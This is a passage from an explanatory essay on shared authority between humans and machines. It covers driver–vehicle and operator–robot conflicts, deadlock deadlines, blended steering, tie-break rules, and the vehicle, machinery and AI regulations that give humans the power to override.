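In Rothfuß's driving simulator, a pair that disagreed for too long lost a few seconds of travel time. On a real road or in a damaged building, the same disagreement could lead to the loss of a vehicle or a life. How such a disagreement goes wrong depends partly on the form of equal authority.

Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, distinguish three degrees of control over a resource such as a robot's steering. A partner with access can use the resource once it is free, one with pre-emption can also take it from the other at any moment, and one with a control guarantee can keep the other from taking it back. Two partners can therefore be equal in two ways. If both have only access, each has to wait until the other lets go. If both can pre-empt, they can keep taking control from each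 other indefinitely, which Tessier and Dehais consider inefficient or even dangerous.

### How long a car can afford to argue

Deadlock occurs when neither partner gives way and the options allow no compromise. The car keeps moving in the meantime, and in five seconds it travels 69 m at 50 km/h or 139 m at 100 km/h.

This puts an upper limit on any deadline. Let D be the distance to the obstacle or junction, v the car's speed, T the time allowed for disagreement and r the time the car needs to respond to a decision. Option i needs a distance dᵢ to be carried out safely. Since any of the options may win, each of them has to fit into the road that is left:

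$$vT + vr + d_i \le D \quad \text{for every } i, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T \le \frac{D - \max_i d_i}{v} - r.$$

The deadline for agreement must leave time to carry out the slowest safe option. Suppose an obstacle lies 120 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car responds within half a second. The slowest safe option is to brake gently at 2 m/s², which takes 48 m. The driver and the car then have 4.7 seconds to agree, so a five-second deadline would be too long.

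Negotiation also requires a minimum amount of time. At Rothfuß's three seconds per option, choosing between braking and steering around the obstacle takes six seconds. Only 4.7 seconds are available here, so this pair shouldn't negotiate. To have enough time, it would need to detect the obstacle about 139 m away.

Altendorf, Weßel and colleagues are more optimistic in *Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations*. They describe settling such conflicts as a fast negotiation rather than a switch, in situations where obstacles or roadworks impair the automation. But if the obstacle in the example were 60 m away, the negotiation would have to end within 0.35 seconds.

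A designer can gain time by letting options expire one by one. Once there is no longer room for gentle braking, the car removes that option, and the driver and the car can go on disagreeing about the rest. If hard braking at 8 m/s² is the slowest option left, the time limit in the 120 m example rises to 7.3 seconds. The stop is then rougher, and there is less room for error if the road is wet.

Slowing down helps more, because the braking distance shrinks with the square of the speed. At 25 km/h, the same pair would have 15 seconds instead of 4.7. A car could therefore ease off as soon as the two proposals differ, as long as nobody is close behind.

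Deadlock is hard to detect early. A designer might program the system to raise an alarm if half the time has passed and neither side has made a second proposal. But this alarm would often be false, because some people wait until the last second and then give way, as several of Rothfuß's volunteers did.

### A robot that turns for home

When a human and a robot can each take control from the other, the typical failure is that they repeatedly reverse each other's decisions. In the conflict for control in Birmingham, the program misinterpreted what the operator was doing. A group in Toulouse studied the opposite case, in which the operator misunderstands the robot.

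In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) tested 23 staff members of two French aerospace institutes. Each sat in a closed room and supervised a real robot outdoors through a screen with a video image, a map and several status displays. The robot drove itself to a search area and prompted the operator to take over near the target, a metal object with a short message on each side. The operator had to bring the camera within 1.5 m to read the messages.

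At that point the experimenter triggered a low-battery alert, and the robot set off for its base. The operator could override it with the joystick, but it headed back again whenever the operator let go. The battery icon turned orange with a message beneath it, the driving mode display flashed twice, and another panel changed to "Back to base". Every operator had practised this failure once during training and had been told to let the robot go immediately.

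In the control group, eight of twelve people kept driving towards the target. The robot's behaviour surprised them, but they said afterwards that they hadn't noticed any of the alerts. The other four quickly saw what had happened and let go.

For the remaining eleven participants, the video went blank for one second when the battery failed. An explanation of the robot's behaviour then replaced the video for three seconds and stayed on top of it for three more when it returned. The robot stood still during this time. All eleven understood the situation, and ten let the robot go.

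| After the battery alert | Control group (12) | With the interruption (11) |
|---|---|---|
| People who kept driving | 8 | 1 |
| Heart rate compared with rest (beats per minute) | +11.5 | +1.6 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 91% | 60% |
| Areas looked at (out of nine) | 4.7 | 7.8 |

The difference in behaviour is unlikely to be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.009. Nine of the eleven looked away from the video area within a second of its going blank, and five of those nine looked directly at the battery gauge. In a later summary, Tessier and Dehais say that nine of the eleven let the robot go, which would not change the overall result much.

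It's harder to say which part of the interruption helped, because the experiment did not test the parts separately. Within a few seconds, the interruption removed the distracting image, explained the conflict and stopped the robot. A halted robot may be enough to make people look for a reason, and an explanation over the running video might have worked as well as one that replaced it. Dehais and colleagues recommend hiding information only as a last resort in very hazardous situations, since even a short loss of the image could be dangerous.

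*Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) looked more closely at people who received no such help. Nine of 13 kept fighting the robot. None of the nine looked at the battery icon in the 50 seconds they had, while all four of the others did. The heart rates of the nine rose to 16.8 beats per minute above rest, compared with 3.2 for the other four. These results don't provide much independent confirmation, because the two samples may well overlap. Adding a single 23-year-old to the first paper's control group would give the average age reported in the second.

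The researchers attribute the missed alerts to attentional tunnelling, which is concentrating so hard on one thing that you miss signals elsewhere. The gaze figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because anyone who drives by camera has to watch the camera image. The untouched battery icon is more convincing, because nine people in a row did not check why the joystick kept losing its effect.

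Tunnelling also makes the conflict worse. An operator who misses the alerts misunderstands the situation, so the robot's next move is another surprise, and the operator concentrates even harder on regaining control.

Detecting this state before or during a conflict would help. The four people who let go had looked around the screen more from the start of the mission and had lower heart rates before the alert, but four people are too few to establish a reliable pattern. Tessier and Dehais describe a detector that combines gaze and heart rate into a single alert level. They show its output for one operator who succumbed to tunnelling and one who didn't. The level was already high for both while they were steering by hand before the conflict, and it differed between them only after the second operator had understood the problem. *Towards Mixed-Initiative Human–Robot Interaction* uses gaze, heart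 rate and key presses to distinguish good missions from bad ones with a firefighting robot.

Tessier and Dehais classify the battery conflict as one between partners who can both pre-empt. Under the instructions, though, the robot had the last word about a low battery. The rule had no effect on the eight operators because they did not know it applied.

The one participant who understood but carried on believed the battery would last. In an earlier flight simulator experiment that Dehais and colleagues cite, two of 13 pilots who received a similar interruption knowingly continued a dangerous landing. An explanation can clear up a misunderstanding, but these three people disagreed with the machine, so their conflicts would have to be settled some other way.

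### Opposing inputs that hide each other

When both partners act on the same control, a conflict can go unnoticed because their inputs cancel out. On the accelerator pedal, this cancellation wasted effort. The danger is greater if the machine moves almost normally while both inputs grow, because it may then lurch when one input stops or something else disturbs the balance.

This contributed to the crash of China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300, at Nagoya on 26 April 1994, which Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reported on in 1996. During the approach, the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which commands the aircraft to abandon the landing and climb. The crew then engaged the autopilot with go-around mode still active. The first officer pushed the control column forward to continue the descent, which moved the elevators at the rear edge of the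 tail. The autopilot responded by tilting the whole horizontal stabiliser the other way, from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up.

For a while the crew and the autopilot opposed each other as the aircraft continued its approach. The crew disconnected the autopilot, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. When engine thrust then increased, the nose rose steeply, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

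Authority was not equal in this cockpit. The captain was in command, and the crew could switch the autopilot off with a button at any time. But they did not realise soon enough that they were in conflict with the autopilot, and they instinctively pushed the control column, which did not disconnect it in go-around mode. Airbus had already offered a modification that would make a strong push do so, but the airline had not yet made this change to the aircraft. The accident therefore provides little evidence on whether equal partners are more dangerous than unequal ones. It does show that having the last word is of little use unless people know when to claim it and can do so with the control already in their hands.

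An obvious early sign of trouble is that both sides push hard but little moves. Since a steady opposing force can be harmless, as it was for the pairs Reed and Peshkin studied, an alarm should respond to forces that keep growing. It should also show the person what the machine is doing and how hard it is pushing.

### A compromise that hits the obstacle

When the driver plans to pass an obstacle on the left and the automation on the right, an equal blend of the two paths hits it, as with the two equally stiff partners at the steering wheel. An unequal blend can hit it too. Suppose the obstacle is 2 m wide and the car 1.8 m, so the middle of the car has to stay at least 1.9 m from the middle of the obstacle. Each partner plans to pass at a distance of 2.5 m. If the driver's path has the weight w, the car ends up

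$$y = 2.5\,(1-w) - 2.5\,w = 2.5\,(1-2w)$$

metres to the right of the obstacle's middle. It hits the obstacle for every weight between 0.12 and 0.88. Giving one side most of the control is therefore no protection unless "most" means almost all. Gradual shifts of authority are risky too. If the driver starts with a weight of 0.95 and the automation slowly gains influence, a car that was going to pass safely on the left drifts back towards the obstacle.

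Blending the driver's plan with the automation's is safe only if every path between the two is safe. This holds when both want to pass on the left but at different distances. A computer can check the blended path for collisions before the car follows it. If the check fails, the partners need to agree on a side before they share the steering again. The check requires the automation to know where the driver is heading, which it may have to guess from a few degrees of steering.

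### Nobody at the controls

Partners can also fail by being too accommodating. Each may believe that the other is in control, so neither takes control. Tessier and Dehais give the example of a crew that assumes the autopilot is flying because it hasn't noticed that the autopilot has disconnected. This may be more likely with two equal partners, since neither has a standing duty to do what the other leaves undone.

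A lack of input is a poor sign that nobody is in control, because a car on a straight road needs hardly any. It is better to prevent such gaps. Whoever hands over control should keep it until the other confirms the change, much as in Owan's consent procedure for the robot arm. Designers can also look for gaps in advance by mapping all the system's states and the steps between them. Tessier and Dehais treat a state with no way out as a sign of conflict.

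Requiring confirmation of a handover doesn't help if the partner in control can no longer act. For example, an operator may lose the radio link before anyone has accepted the handover. The machine then needs a safe action it can take by itself, as it does after a deadlock.

### When stopping is not safe

When the operator and the program disagree and neither has the last word, the usual choice is to stop. Stopping seems neutral because it favors neither side, and a robot in an empty corridor can wait until the two agree. It also helps in one respect, because a stationary machine has no braking distance and can give them more time.

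A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new obstacle for everyone behind it. The same is true on a level crossing or in a smoke-filled tunnel, and an aircraft cannot stop at all. For the robot in Toulouse, stopping would have been the worst outcome in the long run. Its battery was running down, so it would have been stranded next to the target, which neither the operator nor the return procedure was meant to achieve.

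The default state therefore has to depend on the place and the hazard. On a motorway it might be to continue at a moderate speed to the next lay-by. The deadline has to allow for this option, which can be the slowest of all. If the lay-by is 400 m away and the car is doing 100 km/h, braking at 2 m/s² takes 193 m. Allowing half a second to respond, the pair has about seven seconds before the car can no longer stop there gently, and the next lay-by may be several kilometres further on.

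A default can also favour one side. If a driver tries to overtake a truck while the automation is set to stay behind it, the natural safe default is to stay in the lane, which is also the automation's choice. The automation could then prevail in every such dispute by not agreeing.

Designers can instead decide who leads by type of hazard, as the instructions in Toulouse did. If the battery ran low, the robot was to drive itself home. If its ultrasound sensors failed, the operator was to help it around obstacles manually. If the satellite signal or the radio link failed, the operator was to wait, then check the battery before deciding whether to abort. The partner likely to know or do more then leads, and no time is spent negotiating.

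The rules work only if both partners recognise the hazard, and eight of the twelve control participants did not. Two rules can also conflict. If the battery runs low while the ultrasound sensors are not working, one requires the operator to let go of the joystick and the other requires the operator to use it. Someone has to rank the hazards in advance, and a long list of rankings begins to resemble a leader-follower design in which the leader changes.

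An off switch is necessary but is a poor way to settle a conflict. It takes time to reach, and it leaves the person with the whole task, perhaps at the worst moment. Altendorf and colleagues recommend that human and automation each be able to drive without the other, which would at least make it possible for the person to take over. Switching a machine off also does not undo what it has already done. At Nagoya, the stabiliser was still at 12.3 degrees even with the autopilot off.

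### Bargaining in the shadow of a tie-break

If no default is suitable, the design needs a rule for what happens when time runs out. Once the partners know the rule, it affects everything they do beforehand. In the earlier negotiation, for example, the partners have ten seconds to agree on one of three options. Options A, B and C are worth 1, 0.6 and 0.2 to the human, and 0.3, 0.7 and 1 to the machine.

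Suppose the human decides at the deadline. If waiting carries no penalty, the human waits for A, as with Rothfuß's negotiating machine. But if every second of disagreement lowers the human's payoff by 0.05, waiting to the end is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at the start, which is less than the 0.6 from accepting B. After two seconds, eight remain, and waiting is also worth 0.6. From then on the human should hold out for A. A compromise is therefore possible only in the first two seconds, but partners who follow Rothfuß's negotiation model usually concede later. A machine programmed with this tie-break rule should offer B immediately or give up on it.

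A lottery leads to different behaviour. If it picks the human's favourite with probability p and the machine's otherwise, waiting is worth 0.2 + 0.8p to the human and 1 − 0.7p to the machine, ignoring losses from delay. Both prefer B to the lottery if p is between 43% and 50%. Within this range, the lottery encourages compromise because neither side can count on getting its favourite. Outside it, one side still has a reason to wait. A random rule would also be hard to defend after an accident.

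A third possibility is a default that both dislike, such as stopping at the roadside, with a value of 0.1 to each. The human would rather accept C than stop, and the machine would rather accept A. This rule treats the partners equally and gives both a strong reason to agree, but each also has a reason to wait for the other to give way. If both wait too long, the vehicle stops, which is the worst result for both, so this rule leads to more stops.

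### Whether equality survives

One can object that any tie-break brings back a leader. If the driver decides at the deadline, the driver has the control guarantee in Tessier and Dehais's sense, and everything before the deadline was only consultation. On this view, equal authority is either unsafe, because nobody can end a dispute, or not really equal.

Two humans or two machines with equal rights can't both have the last word either. If two people own a house together and disagree about selling it, they can't both get their way. Two delivery robots that meet in a narrow corridor need a rule about which one backs up. The problem arises when parties with equal rights face a choice that can't be split or put off. People don't usually conclude from this that equal partnership between humans is an illusion.

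This is a fair defence against the charge that equality between human and machine is a uniquely confused idea, but it does not show that the partners remain equal under a particular tie-break. Human partners often turn to an outsider, such as a court or a mediator, whose decision favours neither of them in advance. A driver and a car have no outsider to turn to in the few seconds before a junction. If their rule always favours the driver, they are unequal in that respect, just as two business partners would be if one had the casting vote.

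How much this matters depends on what happens before the deadline. Suppose a driver and a car disagree 100 times. They settle 90 disputes early, with each side winning half, and a tie-break rule gives the other ten to the driver. The driver wins 55 and the car 45, which is close to equal. But if the driver knows the rule, waits more often and wins 80 of the 90 early disputes, the result is 90 to 10. Most of the inequality then comes from the bargaining before the rule applies.

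A neutral default, a lottery or a rule that alternates between the two sides would avoid this. Each treats the partners alike, regardless of who is more likely to be right. That is acceptable for a choice between two routes, but when a wrong choice could injure someone, the better-informed side should decide, even though the partners are then no longer equal.

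## What the law says about the last word

Lawmakers have already decided who has the final say over many machines. They usually chose the human, regardless of whether the human or the machine is better informed. The exceptions are fewer and narrower than they first seem.

### The driver's right to overrule

Article 8 of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (1968) requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. Taken literally, this would rule out any assistant that acts against the driver's wishes. An amendment that took effect in 2016 relaxed the rule. A system now satisfies the Convention if it meets the UN's technical regulations for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off.

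The United Nations treaty record lists a further amendment, Article 34bis, as accepted in January 2022. A vehicle normally needs a driver, but under this article an automated driving system that complies with national rules can take the driver's place. The Convention therefore provides for a driver with assistance and for a system that replaces the driver, but it has no category for a driver and a system that are in charge together.

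The UN's technical regulations spell out what overriding means. According to the introduction to UN Regulation 79 on steering, in a 2008 version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the driver can always override steering assistance by a deliberate action, for example to avoid an unexpected object. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, covers newer assistants that steer and control the speed while the driver supervises. The driver can switch such an assistant off at any time, or override it in three ways:

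- Braking overrides the assistant's speed control if it slows the car more than the assistant does. The assistant then stays out until the driver takes a separate action to bring it back.
- Pressing the accelerator overrides it if the driver demands more acceleration than the assistant. In this case the assistant resumes by itself afterwards.
- Steering overrides the assistant's steering, and the force required must not exceed 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag.

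On a steering wheel with a radius of 19 cm, 50 N corresponds to a torque of 9.5 Nm, about three times what the driver in Izadi and Ghasemi's example needed against the stiffer motor. The limit therefore allows quite firm resistance.

The same regulation comes close to giving the driver and the assistant equal authority over lane changes. When the assistant proposes a lane change, it must wait for the driver to confirm, and even then it must not begin if the target lane is blocked or the reason for the change has disappeared. Each side can therefore veto the manoeuvre, but only the driver can override the other's veto, by steering across by hand.

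The 2024 text also mentions manoeuvres that the assistant starts itself, with at least three seconds' notice where possible. A driver who did not respond would be treated as consenting. The text leaves the specific requirements for such manoeuvres blank, but it is no longer the latest version. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists documents from May 2026 that refer to two later series of amendments. An April 2026 entry on the site describes a proposal to drop the requirement that cars prompt drivers to keep their hands on the wheel on motorway-like roads, at up to 130 km/h.

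The assistant takes over only when the driver stops responding. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds, the car must warn them. It must intensify the warning within another three seconds and begin a safe stop at most ten seconds after that. The stop may therefore begin up to 18 seconds after the driver looks away, by which time a car at 100 km/h has travelled 500 m. By monitoring the driver's eyes and hands, the car can often distinguish a driver who can't respond from one who disagrees, which Owan's consent procedure for the robot arm could not do.

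### Stability control and emergency braking

Electronic stability control is the clearest case of a machine acting against the driver. It compares where the driver is steering with how the car is turning. If the two diverge, it brakes individual wheels and can reduce engine power, even while the driver is pressing the accelerator. The machine therefore has precedence on the action level, but the driver still leads on the trajectory level because the system takes its target direction from the steering wheel. UN Regulation 140 allows carmakers to fit an off switch but does not require one.

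Emergency braking acts when the driver has not responded to an imminent collision. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), the driver can override it by steering or by pressing the accelerator to the floor. An alert driver therefore has final authority, but may have only a second or so to use it.

| System | How the driver can overrule it | Whether the driver can switch it off | State when the car starts |
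|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed assistance (Regulation 171) | Steer, brake harder or accelerate harder | Yes, at any time | Off |
| EU speed assistance that limits engine power | Press the accelerator harder or deeper | Yes, fully or partly | On |
| Emergency braking | Steer or press the accelerator to the floor | If the carmaker provides a switch | On |
| Stability control | No direct override while it acts | If the carmaker provides a switch | On |

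The last column matters because many drivers never change a default. The safety systems that the law requires turn back on whenever the car starts, while the driver has to switch on the assistant that mainly adds comfort.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) summarises a proposal for cars in which turning off stability control automatically turns off emergency braking too. The driver would have to take at least two deliberate actions before this could happen. Someone who turns off stability control to get out of deep snow may not intend to lose emergency braking as well.

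A draft act by the European Commission would extend the EU's requirement for automatic emergency braking from collisions with cars to collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. The reliability of these systems was still on the agenda of the UN's working party in January 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. False alarms are a stronger reason to keep an override than any general principle about human authority, because a driver who can see that the road is clear has information the car lacks.

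Speed limiters on heavy trucks give the driver less control than either system. EU law caps most of these trucks at 90 km/h, and pressing the pedal harder does not override the limiter. This suggests that lawmakers will accept a machine having final control over the accelerator if its task is narrow and the driver can predict what it will do.

Australia is not a party to the Vienna Convention, but its rules are similar because it draws on the same UN regulations. The Australian Government (2021) accepts the UN's requirements for braking before a collision with another car as equivalent to its own. Its steering standard (Australian Government, 2018) also requires that the driver still be able to steer effectively if any non-mechanical part of the steering fails.

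An Australian Government consultation draft accepted the UN steering rules as an alternative, except for cars with certain automatic functions. These included functions that propose lane changes or make them without the driver's confirmation, for which the UN had not yet written specific requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 79* lists Australia as applying the UN steering regulation since February 2025. Australia is therefore unlikely to be more permissive about equal authority on the road.

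### A pedal that resists

No specific EU or UN rule seems to cover a fuel-saving pedal like Flad's. The closest law covers intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers who exceed the speed limit or holds them back. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) made such assistance compulsory. According to the Council of the EU (2021), the requirement applied to new vehicle types from July 2022 and to all new vehicles from July 2024.

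The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets carmakers choose a warning, such as a pedal that pushes back, or a speed control that reduces engine power. The driver must be able to override the speed control by a positive action, such as pressing the pedal harder or deeper. Carmakers may not make flooring the pedal the only way to override it, although drivers can choose that stricter setting.

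An override may therefore take some force. In its explanation of the rules, the European Commission describes the driver as always in full control of the speed. That description is generous when the driver has to push against a motor, but it is fair if a slightly firmer push is enough.

The rules are stricter about time. To avoid annoying the driver, a pedal that warns by pushing back must stop within 20 seconds if it is the only warning, or within 12 if a light also flashes. Once a driver overrides the speed control, it stays suspended until, for example, the car is back at or below the limit or the limit drops.

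Flad's pedal would fail both tests if they applied to it. It resists for as long as the driver's speed is uneconomical, which could be most of a half-hour trip. Pressing harder makes the car go faster but does not suspend the assistant. The Vienna Convention, however, probably allows the pedal if it has an off switch or if an ordinary driver can reliably overpower it.

The speed assistance rules set no figure in newtons, so how much pedal force is too much remains unsettled. The 50 N limit for steering is a rough comparison. If the driver's foot presses 20 cm from the pedal's pivot, 50 N corresponds to 10 Nm. The strong setting in Flad's fuel study averaged 6.8 Nm, or 34 N at the foot, which is below that limit. At least one participant faced more than 10 Nm, and the pedal in Flad's car-following test averaged 18.3 Nm, or about 92 N. Legs are stronger than arms, so a higher limit might be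 reasonable for a brief push, but hardly for one lasting several minutes.

A designer could solve the problem by having the assistant give way after one firm push, as the speed control does. The pedal would then comply with the speed assistance rules, but the driver would have final authority and the assistant would be a follower rather than an equal partner in Flad's sense.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wanted drivers to have to perform a sequence of actions to switch off speed assistance, so that they would not confuse this with a temporary override. It also cited a carmakers' survey in which drivers were 90% likely to switch off a system with acoustic warnings. Drivers would presumably also switch off a fuel-saving pedal that annoyed them, which would leave it with no authority.

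Data from the cars may provide better evidence of how people treat a resisting pedal after months of use. Under the speed assistance rules, carmakers have to report how much of the time drivers switch the system off and how often they override it. The European Commission was due to receive the combined figures from July 2024 and at least every six months for two years after that.

### A robot that refuses to change mode

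The main legal text for robots is the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027. It requires that a person who supervises autonomous mobile machinery from a distance can stop it, restart it or send it to a safe position, and receives enough information to know when to intervene. The supervisor therefore has the last word on whether the robot moves, but the regulation gives people no general right to steer a machine that is working autonomously.

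A rescue robot of the Birmingham type is different because its operator can also drive it by joypad. The Regulation keeps an older rule that the operating mode someone selects must override all other modes except the emergency stop. If "autonomy" and "teleoperation" count as operating modes, a robot that permanently refuses the operator's choice would break this rule. A manufacturer could argue that the rule is meant to stop safety measures for different modes from getting mixed up, and that it does not cover a disagreement about who should drive. It is uncertain whether that argument would succeed, and a cautious manufacturer would not rely on it.

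A machine in automatic mode may change its own operating conditions without human intervention if this causes no hazard. This seems to allow a robot to propose a change of level, and perhaps to make one while the operator is silent. It would not allow changes like those in Rothfuß's experiment that sent the robot into boxes its sensors could not detect.

The negotiating version of the switcher falls between these cases. The program can block the operator's change of mode for up to four seconds. At 0.4 m/s, the top speed in the first Birmingham test, a robot travels 1.6 m in that time, which is far enough to hit something. The emergency stop therefore has to work immediately, even during a negotiation. A short delay before a change of mode then seems defensible, because the operator can stop the robot first and negotiate afterwards. But this defence is weak where stopping is itself dangerous,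 as in a burning building.

Safety standards fill in some details, but mostly for factories. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, appeared in a new edition in 2025. It has long included the principle of a single point of control, under which no other source may start a movement or take over control while someone guides a robot with a handheld control unit. Giving the human and the robot equal authority to change who is driving contradicts this principle. A rescue robot is not an industrial robot, so the standard does not bind its designer, but an inspector might well look to it for guidance.

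Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) adds requirements for high-risk systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop it safely. The Act sets no maximum time for an override, but it requires oversight to be effective, so an override that comes too late to prevent a collision would not meet the requirement.

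Neither design is clearly high-risk. Cars fall mostly outside the Act's direct requirements, although EU lawmakers must take those requirements into account when they write new vehicle rules on AI safety components. A fuel-saving assistant is probably not a safety component. Under the 2024 text, a robot could be high-risk if machine learning performs one of its safety functions and an outside body has to assess it. The Birmingham switcher would probably not qualify, because it uses three fixed rules and was not built to prevent accidents. A robot that had learned from data when to take control from an operator in danger might qualify.

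"EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as dispatching emergency services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A robot manufacturer also needs to check how far the amended Act still applies directly to machinery, because the Act's overlap with product law was one of the issues in the reform.

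### Who answers for a joint decision

The usual argument for having a leader is that everyone knows whom to blame. UNECE follows this argument in Regulation 171, which keeps the driver responsible even for manoeuvres the assistant starts. But the regulation sets conditions for approving vehicles, while national courts decide who pays or goes to prison after an accident.

The same document shows the weakness of this position. According to its introduction, drivers tend to supervise an assistant less closely the better it works, and current monitoring can't directly detect when a driver's mind is elsewhere. The driver is therefore responsible for attention that the assistant tends to reduce and the car can't directly check.

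*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator can absorb the blame for the failure of a system over which they had little control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A human who leads in name only is the most obvious person to be blamed in this way.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how hard it can be to tell whether this has happened. In March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving and relied on the operator to intervene, but the operator was looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company. The crash was not beyond her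 control, because she could have prevented it by watching the road. But the company had given her a job that people are known to do badly, and had removed a safeguard for when she failed.

It is unfair to hold drivers responsible when they cannot intervene. Regulation 171 partly addresses this by giving the manufacturer a matching duty to ensure that the driver can control the result of whatever the assistant does, allowing for the time a person needs to react. If a car swerves and leaves the driver only half a second to correct it, the manufacturer will struggle to claim that the driver was in charge. The duty at least makes such cases recognisable.

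Even if a robot had equal authority with a human, its share of the liability would fall on the manufacturer, the owner or an insurer, because a machine has no money and can't go to prison. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes it easier to hold manufacturers liable for products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and an injured person has to prove only that a defect caused the harm, not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link.

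It is unclear what would count as a defect in a car that has equal authority with its driver. Suppose the car keeps trying to turn left for eight seconds, the driver gives in, and the car hits a cyclist whom the driver had seen. The car negotiated as designed, and the driver agreed. The manufacturer could blame the driver for giving in, while the driver could say that the car's persistence suggested it had information the driver lacked. A record of every proposal and its timing would show who gave way and when, but not whether giving way was reasonable. That depends on what the driver could be expected to know about how the car negotiates.
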